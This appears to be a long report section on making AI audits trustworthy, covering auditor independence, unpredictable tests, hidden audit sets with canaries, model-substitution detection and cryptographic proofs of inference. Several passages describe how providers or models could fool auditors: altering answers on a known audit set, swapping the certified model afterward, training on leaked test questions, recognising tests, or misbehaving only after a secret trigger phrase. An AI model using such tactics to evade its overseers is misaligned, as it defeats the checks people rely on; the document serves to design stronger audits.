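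Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without repeat measurements, auditors could accept a higher fee and still invent numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, a firm with a reputation for leniency would continue to attract clients. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but call these figures far from definitive.

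### Reputation and credit ratings

The need to protect their reputations, often cited as a check on auditors, did not stop auditors in Gujarat from falsely passing 29 percent of readings. The argument is that a certificate from a firm that passes everyone is worth nothing, so companies with good products should pay more for a stricter auditor. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

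Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are a harder test of the reply, because a few large agencies dominated the market and had well-known reputations to lose. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the crisis, agencies gave top grades to many securities built from risky mortgages, then had to downgrade many of them.

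Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of what went wrong with credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that had both judged collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by a pool of loans or other debts. The surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had better judgments in-house than the ones it sold. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

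These findings suggest that a valuable reputation didn't stop agencies from favoring paying clients. They don't prove that the payment system caused the crisis, since the agencies also underestimated how many mortgages could fail at once. Laws in many countries also gave ratings an official role, so borrowers needed a rating even if readers doubted it. A law requiring AI audits would similarly create demand for them even if nobody trusted them.

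Reputation probably disciplines auditors even less when they audit for rare disasters. Suppose a mild report protects $100,000 of an auditor's yearly profit, and exposure would destroy an audit business worth $5 million. A purely selfish auditor will write the mild report unless the chance of exposure is above 2 percent. If only a disaster would expose the auditor, and the overlooked flaw has a 1 in 200 chance of causing one, the expected loss is $25,000. If random rechecks would expose the mild report 20 percent of the time, the expected loss rises to $1 million. Reputation can then discipline the auditor, because the rechecks produce the information it depends on.

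### The accusations against Delve

A dispute over security certificates shows how an intermediary might make auditors more dependent. In March 2026, an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused the startup Delve of faking compliance for its customers (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). Delve sells software that helps companies get certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses how a company protects its customers' data.

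DeepDelver alleged that Delve produced fake evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that the audit firms only signed them. It based the accusations on a leaked spreadsheet of draft reports for hundreds of clients. compliancehub.wiki describes the 493 or 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak as essentially identical.

According to Inc., Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated". Templates could explain much of the shared wording, especially in drafts, but they would not explain identical test results for companies with different computer systems. Those results are therefore the most useful for an investigator to compare.

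*Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that Y Combinator, an investor in Delve, cut ties with the company and that a class action followed. The article presents the accusations against Delve as established, but filing a lawsuit doesn't prove them.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes the allegation that Delve routed its customers through particular audit firms. If it did, an auditor who displeased Delve risked losing the clients Delve sent. The customers also had little reason to want a stricter auditor, since Delve reportedly promised a SOC 2 report in days rather than the usual six to twelve months. IANS warns that if the certificates are flawed, legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on them, some of which may have believed their audits were real.

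### The White House accord

The largest AI developers are about to choose their own auditors. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from the auditors and the internal teams and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

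The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it as only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The text contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary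 and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will examine. It could ask candidates how demanding those standards should be, then hire the one whose answer suits it best. Under the accord, the test is also whether the controls work "as intended", so the company sets its own standard, as it does under the Illinois framework.

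In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticizes the accord for not defining who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from the minimum qualifications she recommends. But the gaps she identifies are real. For example, the accord doesn't expressly stop a company from having its controls evaluated by the firm that helped design them.

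The board committee could make the auditors more independent by choosing and paying them itself, without involving the managers whose work they examine. But the directors still represent the company, which may suffer if bad findings become public. The webindia123 account of the accord mentions no duty to publish the auditor's report, although the signatories say their four layers will give the public confidence.

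### Other ways to choose and pay

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Until then, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties and contracts to include standard terms that make it harder to shop for a favorable auditor. They also want a cooling-off period before anyone moves between the AI industry and an audit role, in either direction. Whoever pays for the audit, an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer soon has a reason to be lenient.

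The alternatives below differ in who chooses the auditor as well as who pays.

| Who pays | Who chooses | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, in advance | The developer | The auditor keeps this fee after a harsh report but may lose the next contract. |
| Developers, through a common pool | A regulator, at random | It needs several qualified auditors and a fee that covers thorough work. |
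| Customers or investors | The people who pay | Each may wait for someone else to buy the report. |
| An insurer | The insurer | It may ignore harm that its policy doesn't cover. |
| The government | A public agency | Budget cuts or political pressure can weaken the audit. |

Rating agencies agreed to be paid upfront in a 2008 settlement with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo. Upfront payment prevents a borrower from withholding the fee after seeing a disappointing grade, but the borrower still chooses the agency.

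The common pool has the best evidence behind it because it resembles the Gujarat reform, but it would be harder to run for frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could measure smoke from a boiler. Far fewer organizations can assess whether a frontier model would help someone build a biological weapon, and some of those have past or present ties to the developers. A regulator might have to exclude firms with conflicts of interest and then draw from a short list.

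Repeat checks would also need adapting, because a developer may change its model between audits, while two laboratories measuring the same pollutant a week apart can expect similar results. The developer would have to keep the version the first auditor tested, and both auditors would need the same rules for scoring answers. A body that audits the auditors could then repeat a random share of the tests.

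Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of a frontier developer surely would. A single term of perhaps three years, with no renewal, would let the auditor use that knowledge without having to please the developer to keep the job. Term limits alone aren't enough if developers still choose their auditors. Gujarat's auditors already had a three-year limit under the usual system, but a lenient firm that had to leave one plant could expect its reputation for leniency to get it hired at another.

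## Tests the company cannot anticipate

An independent auditor can still get a false result if the company knows what the test will contain. Volkswagen's engineers had the official driving schedule, and Meta's staff knew which searches Japanese regulators ran. AI auditors can draw their questions at random or keep them secret, much as European regulators now test cars on routes that vary. But economists have found that an announced test sometimes works better.

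### When to announce the test

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares high-stakes testing to catching speeding drivers. Suppose the police can watch only a tenth of the roads. If they announce which ones, drivers will slow down there and nowhere else. If they keep the locations secret, drivers will slow down everywhere or nowhere, depending on whether the risk of a fine outweighs the time they save.

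An auditor who can test for only 10 of 100 dangerous abilities has the same choice. Suppose the developer loses $1 million for each ability the auditor finds. If the auditor announces the 10, the developer will remove them as long as each costs less than $1 million to remove. If the auditor keeps them secret, the developer expects to lose $100,000 for each of the 100 abilities it leaves in place. It will then remove all 100 if removal costs $50,000 each, but none if removal costs $300,000 each, in which case the auditor should have announced the list. At $300,000 each, a secret test would work only if the auditor tested more than 30 abilities or the penalty rose above $3 million.

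Lazear recommends telling students who find learning difficult exactly what a test will require. A published list of minimum requirements may likewise prompt more effort from a struggling developer than a secret test would.

A developer may also know better than the auditor which tests are easy to pass. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to this case. An employer wants effort on two tasks, but the agent finds one of them easier, and only the agent knows which. If pay rises in a straight line with each result and the agent knows the rates, no choice of contracts can make both types of agent work on both tasks. The employer can instead write two pay formulas, each favoring one task, and choose between them by coin toss without telling the agent which was chosen.

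Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between two safety tests. The auditor will give one test a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, but the developer doesn't know which. If it puts everything into one test, it will score 9 or 1. If it splits the effort equally, it will score 5 either way. A developer that dislikes risk will split its effort even if one test is slightly easier to prepare for, while one that doesn't mind risk will put everything into the easier test.

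The uncertainty has a cost, because agents want extra pay for bearing risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that an announced formula is better in any of these cases:

- The employer already knows which task the agent finds easier.
- The agent minds risk too little to work on both tasks.
- The employer doesn't value balanced effort highly enough.

A secret formula is better if, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task, or if the agent is very risk-averse and the employer can measure results accurately.

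A large AI company may not care much about the risk in a single score, but a pass mark can make it act as if it did. If the pass mark is 4, the developer in the example is certain to pass if it splits its effort between the tests, but passes only half the time if it concentrates on one. If the pass mark is 8, the developer has a reason to take the risk, because it can pass only by gambling on one test.

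### Schedules that companies learn

Random questions are less useful if the company knows when the auditor will ask them. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors run only once every three, six or 12 days, on a predictable schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that air around monitors on the six-day schedule was significantly worse on the days between measurements. Cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the temporary cuts in pollution. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) has since reported that such monitoring led to underreporting of air pollution. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), sites that took readings every third day had about 9 percent more soot when their monitors were off.

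*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomized trial of inspections in Chile, which bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. The researchers varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited fish markets, and sent people posing as customers to try to buy hake. Predictable visits became less effective over time because vendors moved their sales to other days and markets. More surprisingly, frequent visits worked less well than infrequent ones. Vendors learned something about how inspectors worked from each visit, and many learned to keep the hake out of sight and sell it only on request.

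A secret set of AI test questions can become less useful in the same way. Once an auditor sends a question to the developer's computers, the developer can keep a copy and train its model on it. An auditor who tests every month therefore needs many more new questions than one who tests once a year.

### Hiding the real questions among decoys

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an auditor to collect answers without revealing which questions count. Its main example is a model that approves or rejects people from two groups. The parity gap, d, is the difference between the groups' approval rates, which Aïvodji and colleagues also used to measure unfairness. The model passes if the size of the gap is at most a tolerance, ε.

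In an ordinary audit, the company can see the audit set, meaning the inputs on which the auditor judges the model. It can therefore alter a few answers without changing the model its customers use. Each alteration moves one group's approval rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so alterations in the smaller group have the most effect. To pass, the company has to alter at least

m = (|d| − ε) × n<sub>min</sub>

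answers, rounded up, where n<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group. Suppose the audit set has 200 people from each group and the gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. The company then needs to alter only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

The auditor can look for alterations with canaries, which are test inputs whose true answers the auditor already knows. For instance, the auditor could submit an application as an ordinary customer, record the decision, and include the same application in the audit. A different decision the second time would suggest tampering. The chance that at least one canary exposes the company is

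1 − (1 − qm/n)<sup>k</sup>

where n is the number of answers, k is the number of canaries, and q is the chance that the company fails to recognize a canary. With 5 canaries and q = 0.8, the chance of catching 2 alterations among 400 answers is only about 2 percent.

The proposed audit hides the audit set inside a larger candidate set:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a candidate set of, say, 2,000 people.
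2. The company runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a short code that commits it to that table.
3. The auditor picks 400 people at random and retrieves only their answers, using a cryptographic method called private information retrieval.
4. The auditor calculates the parity gap from those 400 answers.

Private information retrieval lets someone look up an entry in a database without the owner learning which one. In a simplified version, the database contains the answers 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it. The company multiplies each encrypted number by the answer in the same position and adds up the results, without being able to read the list or the results. The auditor decrypts the total, which is the third answer. One lookup in a database of about a gigabyte took roughly 0.12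 seconds.

The company now has to alter its table without knowing which answers the auditor will see. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample may show a larger gap than the whole table. Godinot and colleagues prove that the company will pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it alters

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n<sub>min</sub>)) × N<sub>min</sub>

answers, where N<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. For a 95 percent chance of passing, δ is 0.05 and the square root is about 0.21. The company would alter 220 of the 2,000 answers, and five canaries would expose it about 37 percent of the time.

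That is a large improvement on 2 percent, but it depends on the company being very cautious. The number of alterations the formula gives is sufficient, but the company may need far fewer. If it would accept an even chance of passing, it only has to reduce the gap in the whole table to the tolerance, which takes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 alterations.

| Audit | Company's chance of passing | Altered answers | Chance of exposure |
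|---|---|---|---|
| Known set of 400 | Certain, unless exposed | 2 | 2% |
| Hidden set, using the formula | At least 95% | 220 | 37% |
| Hidden set, direct estimate | About 95% | About 85 | 16% |
| Hidden set | About 50% | 10 | 2% |

The direct estimate assumes approval rates near 50 percent and a tolerance of 0.1. Under these assumptions, a company that altered nothing would pass about 41 percent of the time, because a sample of 400 is too small to reliably measure an excess of one percentage point.

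The formula can provide its 95 percent guarantee only if the tolerance is above about 0.21, since otherwise the company would have to reduce the gap below zero. A more precise version of the proof lowers the number of alterations to 198 and the required tolerance to 0.187. Both tolerances would be very lenient, since the largest gap that Godinot and colleagues measured in their experiments was 0.164.

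Those experiments used records of credit card customers and criminal defendants, along with social media posts. In each, a company tried to hide half of its parity gap. For race in the defendants' data, 50 canaries would expose the company 68 percent of the time in an ordinary audit and 90 percent of the time with a hidden set. But in all seven comparisons, the tolerance was too small for the formula's guarantee, here set at 80 percent. The figures for hidden sets therefore assume that the company erases its entire gap, not half as in an ordinary audit, which is why each canary is about twice as likely to expose it. A company that erased half the gap across the candidate set would alter the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit and run the same risk of exposure.

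Hiding the audit set is still worthwhile, because the company can no longer be sure of passing by altering two answers. It must either alter many more or accept a substantial risk of failing. But to catch a small number of alterations, the auditor mostly needs more canaries. The auditor would need more than 500 to have a 90 percent chance of catching 10 alterations among 2,000 answers.

Cheating is easier when the groups are very unequal in size. In the social media data, one group accounted for only 8 percent of the posts and the gap was tiny, so even 50 canaries would expose the company less than 3 percent of the time. The auditor can reduce the problem by sampling equal numbers from each group. A company could also treat everyone in the candidate set fairly and keep discriminating outside it, so the set has to resemble the company's real customers.

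### What the auditor knows and the company doesn't

An auditor can also collect examples with known correct answers, such as posts that a moderation filter should clearly allow, and compare the company's answers with them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies this method. If the company's answers are fair but disagree with too many of the examples, the auditor suspects that the company altered its answers.

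The examples the auditor uses to judge accuracy have to be private. An audit only makes sense if the auditor believes that some set of answers could be both fair and reasonably accurate. A company that knows how the auditor judges accuracy can work out such a set and submit it, so a well-known public dataset gives the auditor little protection.

Even when the test examples are private, a company can hide some unfairness, because the auditor has to allow for the mistakes an honest company's model would make. Suppose the auditor tests 500 people from each group and allows up to 150 errors in total. A company whose model makes 120 errors can alter 30 correct answers and hide 6 percentage points of unfairness. It can hide more if some of its alterations happen to correct the model's mistakes.

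Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such audits with census records and photographs of celebrities, and found that companies could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to identify smiles, the gap a company could hide fell toward zero as the auditor used more examples. Good models rarely give different answers on this task, so altered answers stood out. In the other three cases, which included predicting whether someone had a job, companies could still hide some unfairness from an auditor with 5,000 examples.

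A company could instead answer honestly during the audit and change its model afterward. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the new model must give the same answers on the audit set, since the auditor could ask those questions again. They prove that if a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling.

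A random sample doesn't protect the auditor much either. If the auditor asks about a random 10 percent of each group, the company can still choose between models whose parity gaps differ by as much as 1.8, out of a possible 2. The audit may have measured the original model accurately, but it puts almost no limit on the replacement's gap. In experiments on three datasets, simple models left companies little room to change the gap this way when data was plentiful, but flexible models based on decision trees left nearly the maximum on two of the datasets. Large language models are far more flexible than any of these. The 2024 paper therefore argues that regulators need more than black-box access. A company that has committed to a particular model can't switch to another undetected.

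### A published metric that survives rewording

A test doesn't need to be secret if knowing it gives a company no advantage. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) design a fully public metric for platforms that recommend content. They consider a regulator who scores each post with an automated detector and limits the average score of the posts users see. A platform could meet the limit by showing harmful posts worded in ways the detector misses.

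Burnat and Davidson propose publishing groups of posts that mean the same thing and giving every post the highest score in its group. One group might contain statements that the writer hates, despises, detests or loathes women. If the highest score in that group is 0.85, a version the detector scored at 0.10 also counts as 0.85, so the platform gains nothing by switching between them. They prove that this is the smallest correction that treats every wording in a group alike without lowering any post's score.

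The corrected score also limits how much harmful content the platform can be showing. If every harmful group contains at least one version that scores α or more, then

share of harmful content ≤ (average corrected score)/α + error allowance

The error allowance covers mistakes in grouping and labeling the posts. With α = 0.85, a limit of 0.20 and no such mistakes, at most 24 percent of what users see can be harmful. In a made-up catalog of ten posts, a platform that maximized its own benefit could meet the same limit under the uncorrected metric while showing only harmful posts. Under the corrected metric, the harmful share fell to 7.4 percent.

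The guarantee depends on the quality of the groups and the detector. If the detector scores every version of some harmful message at 0.05 or below, the same limit of 0.20 allows a harmful share of up to 400 percent, so it rules out nothing. High average agreement among the people who label posts isn't enough either, because a platform could find one mislabeled post and show it to everyone. Burnat and Davidson leave out wordings that a platform invents after the regulator publishes the groups, and they tested the metric only on synthetic data.

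An auditor could adapt the idea to chatbots by scoring each dangerous request by the worst answer to any of its rewordings. If a model refuses each of ten rewordings 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will refuse all ten only about 60 percent of the time. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model would respond to a determined attacker, who can also try ten times. The auditor should report the number of rewordings, because the same model would score worse with twenty.

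### Sampling from real use

The most direct way to learn how a company treats its customers is to become one. The mystery shoppers in Chile could find hake that vendors hid from inspectors, because vendors had to offer it to somebody to sell it. An AI auditor could open accounts under ordinary names, pay the usual price and spread its questions over several months. The company could agree to this in advance without learning which accounts were the auditor's. Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so the auditor would have to ask each question many times, both as an ordinary customer and as a known auditor, before treating a difference as evidence of tampering.

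The auditor can also examine a random sample of real customer conversations. This avoids the problem of models that recognize tests, but the sample may miss rare dangers. If 100 of a million conversations contain a dangerous answer, a random sample of 3,000 has only about a 26 percent chance of including any of them.

An auditor can find more dangerous conversations by sampling suspicious ones more heavily. Suppose an automated filter flags 10,000 of a million conversations, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones, and the auditor has time to read 3,000. If the auditor reads 2,000 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random, about 16 will be dangerous, and multiplying by five gives an estimate of 80 among all those flagged. The auditor should spend the other 1,000 readings on a random sample of the unflagged conversations, in case the filter misses something common. The company shouldn't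 choose the filter, since it could pick one that overlooks its worst failures. It also shouldn't know which period the sample will cover, or it could behave better only during that period, as polluters did on the days when air monitors ran.

### The fairness objection

A company can reasonably call it unfair to fail on criteria it couldn't know. Secrecy can also protect a careless or biased auditor, because outsiders can't check whether the questions were sensible. Developers with little money may suffer most, since they can't afford to prepare for everything.

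Ederer and colleagues trace the case for unseen tests to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole subject if they couldn't predict which part the examiners would test. Students generally accept unseen exams because they know the syllabus. An auditor can likewise publish the dangers it tests for, the scoring rules and the pass mark, and keep only the specific questions secret. Keeping the scoring weights secret, as in Ederer and colleagues' model, is harder to defend, because a company might then pass or fail by chance.

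Random selection also protects the company. In the paper on hidden audit sets, Godinot and colleagues point out that companies will accept a uniform random draw more easily than a tailored sample, which could look chosen to produce a particular result. Their method also lets the company help choose the candidate set and object to unrepresentative cases before the draw.

The auditor can show that it didn't choose the questions after seeing the answers by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the questions before the test, then releasing them once it stops using them. The company could then challenge badly worded questions, and outsiders could judge the quality of the test. Questions about biological weapons may be too dangerous to release, but a second auditor could review them in private.

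## Deeper access and proof that the certified system is the one in use

Even if auditors keep their questions secret, the answers show only how a model responded to those questions. Auditors need more than chat access to learn what it might do on inputs nobody has tried. They also need some assurance that the model they examined is the one customers get.

### What each kind of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries will miss too much. The table adapts the paper's categories.

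| What the auditor receives | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Running test questions and trying prompts designed to get around refusals |
| The probability of each possible next word | Seeing how close the model came to a different answer |
| Parameters | Calculating which changes to a prompt would do most to cause a harmful answer, inspecting internal activity, and retraining a copy |
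| Training data and code | Looking for leaked test questions, tampered data or private records |
| Company records and staff | Finding tests the company ran but didn't publish, and asking why |

Suppose a model misbehaves only after a secret three-word phrase, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. There are 125 trillion such phrases, and an auditor sending 1,000 queries a second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. An auditor with access to the model's parameters can calculate which words push it toward misbehaving and use that to guide the search, though the search may still fail.

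Retraining a copy can reveal dangerous knowledge that a model normally refuses to share. If a little extra training makes the model explain how to produce a nerve agent, anyone who stole the parameters could get the same explanation. An auditor who can only send queries can't tell whether the model or a separate filter refused a request, since both may give the same reply.

Companies have argued that auditors don't need this much access. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs, and they call the claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point, because auditors can learn little about a neural network's behavior from source code without the parameters, but that is a reason to provide the parameters too.

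The more serious objection is that auditors could leak what they see. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors send programs to the developer's computers, which would run them on the model and return the results without letting anyone copy the parameters. Auditors could also work in secure rooms or under strict legal agreements.

As of January 2024, the voluntary outside audits that Casper and colleagues knew of had involved only queries and limited documents. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products. The exceptions depend on individual contracts, such as those that let METR read Anthropic's unredacted risk reports in 2026. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals and training processes as well. They suggest that an AI system could summarize material too sensitive to share, though the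 auditor would then have to trust that system.

### A different model behind the same name

An auditor could study every parameter of a model and still not know whether customers receive that model, because the developer may serve them a different one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for models that customers use over the internet. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores its parameters less precisely. It may also switch models innocently, to cope with heavy demand.

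Cai and colleagues tried several ways to detect a substitution.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a program to recognize the model's writing | It was right about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, when the substitute was a quantized version. |
| Ask the model what it is | It usually named its family, but gave technical details correctly less than 5 percent of the time. Hidden instructions could make it claim another identity. |
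| Compare many answers statistically | The test did no better than chance when the provider substituted only 20 percent of answers. |
| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test and its quantized version 77.8 percent. |
| Compare the probabilities of each word | This gave the strongest evidence, but small differences also arose between honest setups. |

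The last method requires the provider to disclose the probabilities, and in March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed disclosed none. A provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Methods that use only text have since improved. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. For each token, meaning a word or part of a word, the surprise s is minus the logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives it. The score for the whole reply is

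z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where H is the surprise expected at that point and σ² is its variance. A genuine reply should score near 0. The method first adjusts for the provider's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. It then counts the replies that score above 3 and compares the count with what honest setups produce.

With 200 prompts, which cost less than 16 cents, the method had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9 percent for each of 26 services that appeared honest. When 10 percent of a provider's replies came from a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It performed worst when the substitute was an older release of the same model, run on its developer's own platform with default settings. It detected that substitution only 7 percent of the time, even when a quarter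 of replies were affected.

The method also accepts moderate quantization as honest, and it requires a copy of the advertised model, which customers of closed models don't have. An auditor might have one, but would have to pass for an ordinary customer, as the mystery shoppers in Chile did.

### Committing to a model and proving its answers

Cryptography offers a way to check every reply, including those that no auditor requested. It would work as follows:

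1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's parameters. If it changed even one parameter, the commitment would no longer match.
2. The auditor then draws the test questions, and the developer proves that the committed model produced the answers.
3. If the model passes, the auditor includes the commitment in the certificate.
4. Each time a customer sends a prompt, the developer returns a reply and a proof that the committed model produced it.
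5. The customer's software checks the proof against the certificate.

An updated model would need a new commitment, so customers could see that the old certificate no longer covered it.

The customer can check a proof without repeating all the work. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer says that A times B equals C, where each is a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Ordinary multiplication takes a billion steps. A checker can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether

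A(Br) = Cr

This takes about three million steps, and if C is wrong, a random r drawn from a large enough range will almost certainly expose the error. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks, which work even if the customer doesn't have the tables. A zero-knowledge version also keeps the parameters secret.

### What the proofs cost

Proofs of this kind are now possible for large models but remain expensive. In early November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which the company has released as open source. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system and compares it with FlashProve.

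| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them used for each token | Qwen2.5 32B, with about 32 billion |
| Speed on one chip | About 111 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Keeps parameters secret | Yes | No |

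A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same text, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. For FlashProve, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites 71 to 93 times the time needed to process a prompt, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives 70 to 95 times. The multiples use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Both systems are still a great advance on zkLLM, from 2024, which took 388 seconds on a model with only 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

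Sable does not keep a model's parameters secret. Solberg calculates that a closed model's parameters would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the current version suits models whose parameters are already public.

Both systems also require changing the model. Chips normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly with the hardware and the number of other requests. A proof requires exact results, so both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's converted model picked the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. On two other models, the conversion changed benchmark scores by less than two percentage points. An auditor should therefore test the converted version, and the developer has to serve it.

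Song's design avoids the conversion by checking random parts of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. But at its default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation or replace almost half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, would exceed these limits. Lowering both limits to a tenth would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

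*Towards Verifiable AI* gives up more certainty for more speed. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals only a few randomly chosen paths through it. For the same 7-billion-parameter model, committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and a customer can check the result in about 12 milliseconds. However, each proof includes some of the model's parameters.

A developer could also prove a random sample of its replies in full. Suppose it must prove one in every 1,000, chosen at random after it has committed to all of them, and a proof takes 50 times as much computation as a reply. Proofs would then add only 5 percent to its computation. If it used a cheaper model for 10,000 of a million replies, the sample would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing them all. But if it swapped a single reply to deceive one customer, it would escape detection 99.9 percent of the time.

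### Secure hardware

Secure hardware slows the model much less. Some recent chips can run a model in an isolated area that the computer's operator can't read or alter. The chip measures the software and parameters loaded into that area and signs the result with a key certified by the manufacturer. A customer can compare the signed measurement with the one in the system's certificate. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model this way with 64 simultaneous requests, the number of tokens it produced per second fell by less than 3 percent.

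Secure hardware requires the customer to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI provider. Song lists several ways this trust could fail, including stolen signing keys, flawed built-in software and leaks through side channels such as power use. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 chip protects against. This matters for certification because the chips may be in the auditee's own building. Secure hardware is probably good enough to stop a provider from quietly saving money, but it is less convincing against a developer with a strong reason to deceive and the skill to tamper with chips.

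### Audits of secret data and training

Proofs can also show how a developer made a model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) presents a method called ZkAudit. The developer commits to its training data and parameters, and proves that training on that data produced those parameters. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data or the model, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct. For example, a publisher could learn whether a particular book was in the training data without seeing the rest.

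The proof of training stops a developer from committing to a clean dataset that it never used. But the answer still depends on what the publisher's test checks for. If the test looks only for exact copies, a developer that trained on a close paraphrase can truthfully answer no.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated ZkAudit on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as still early prototypes. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports the newest timings for language models, from tests on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Proving the operations it covers took between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens. Committing to the parameters took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion, or about half an hour for the largest model.

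A single prover that takes 130.6 seconds for every 512 tokens would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion tokens, and developers train their leading models on many trillions. A developer could instead save copies of the model throughout training and prove only a random sample of the steps between them. That would expose widespread cheating but could easily miss a brief change.

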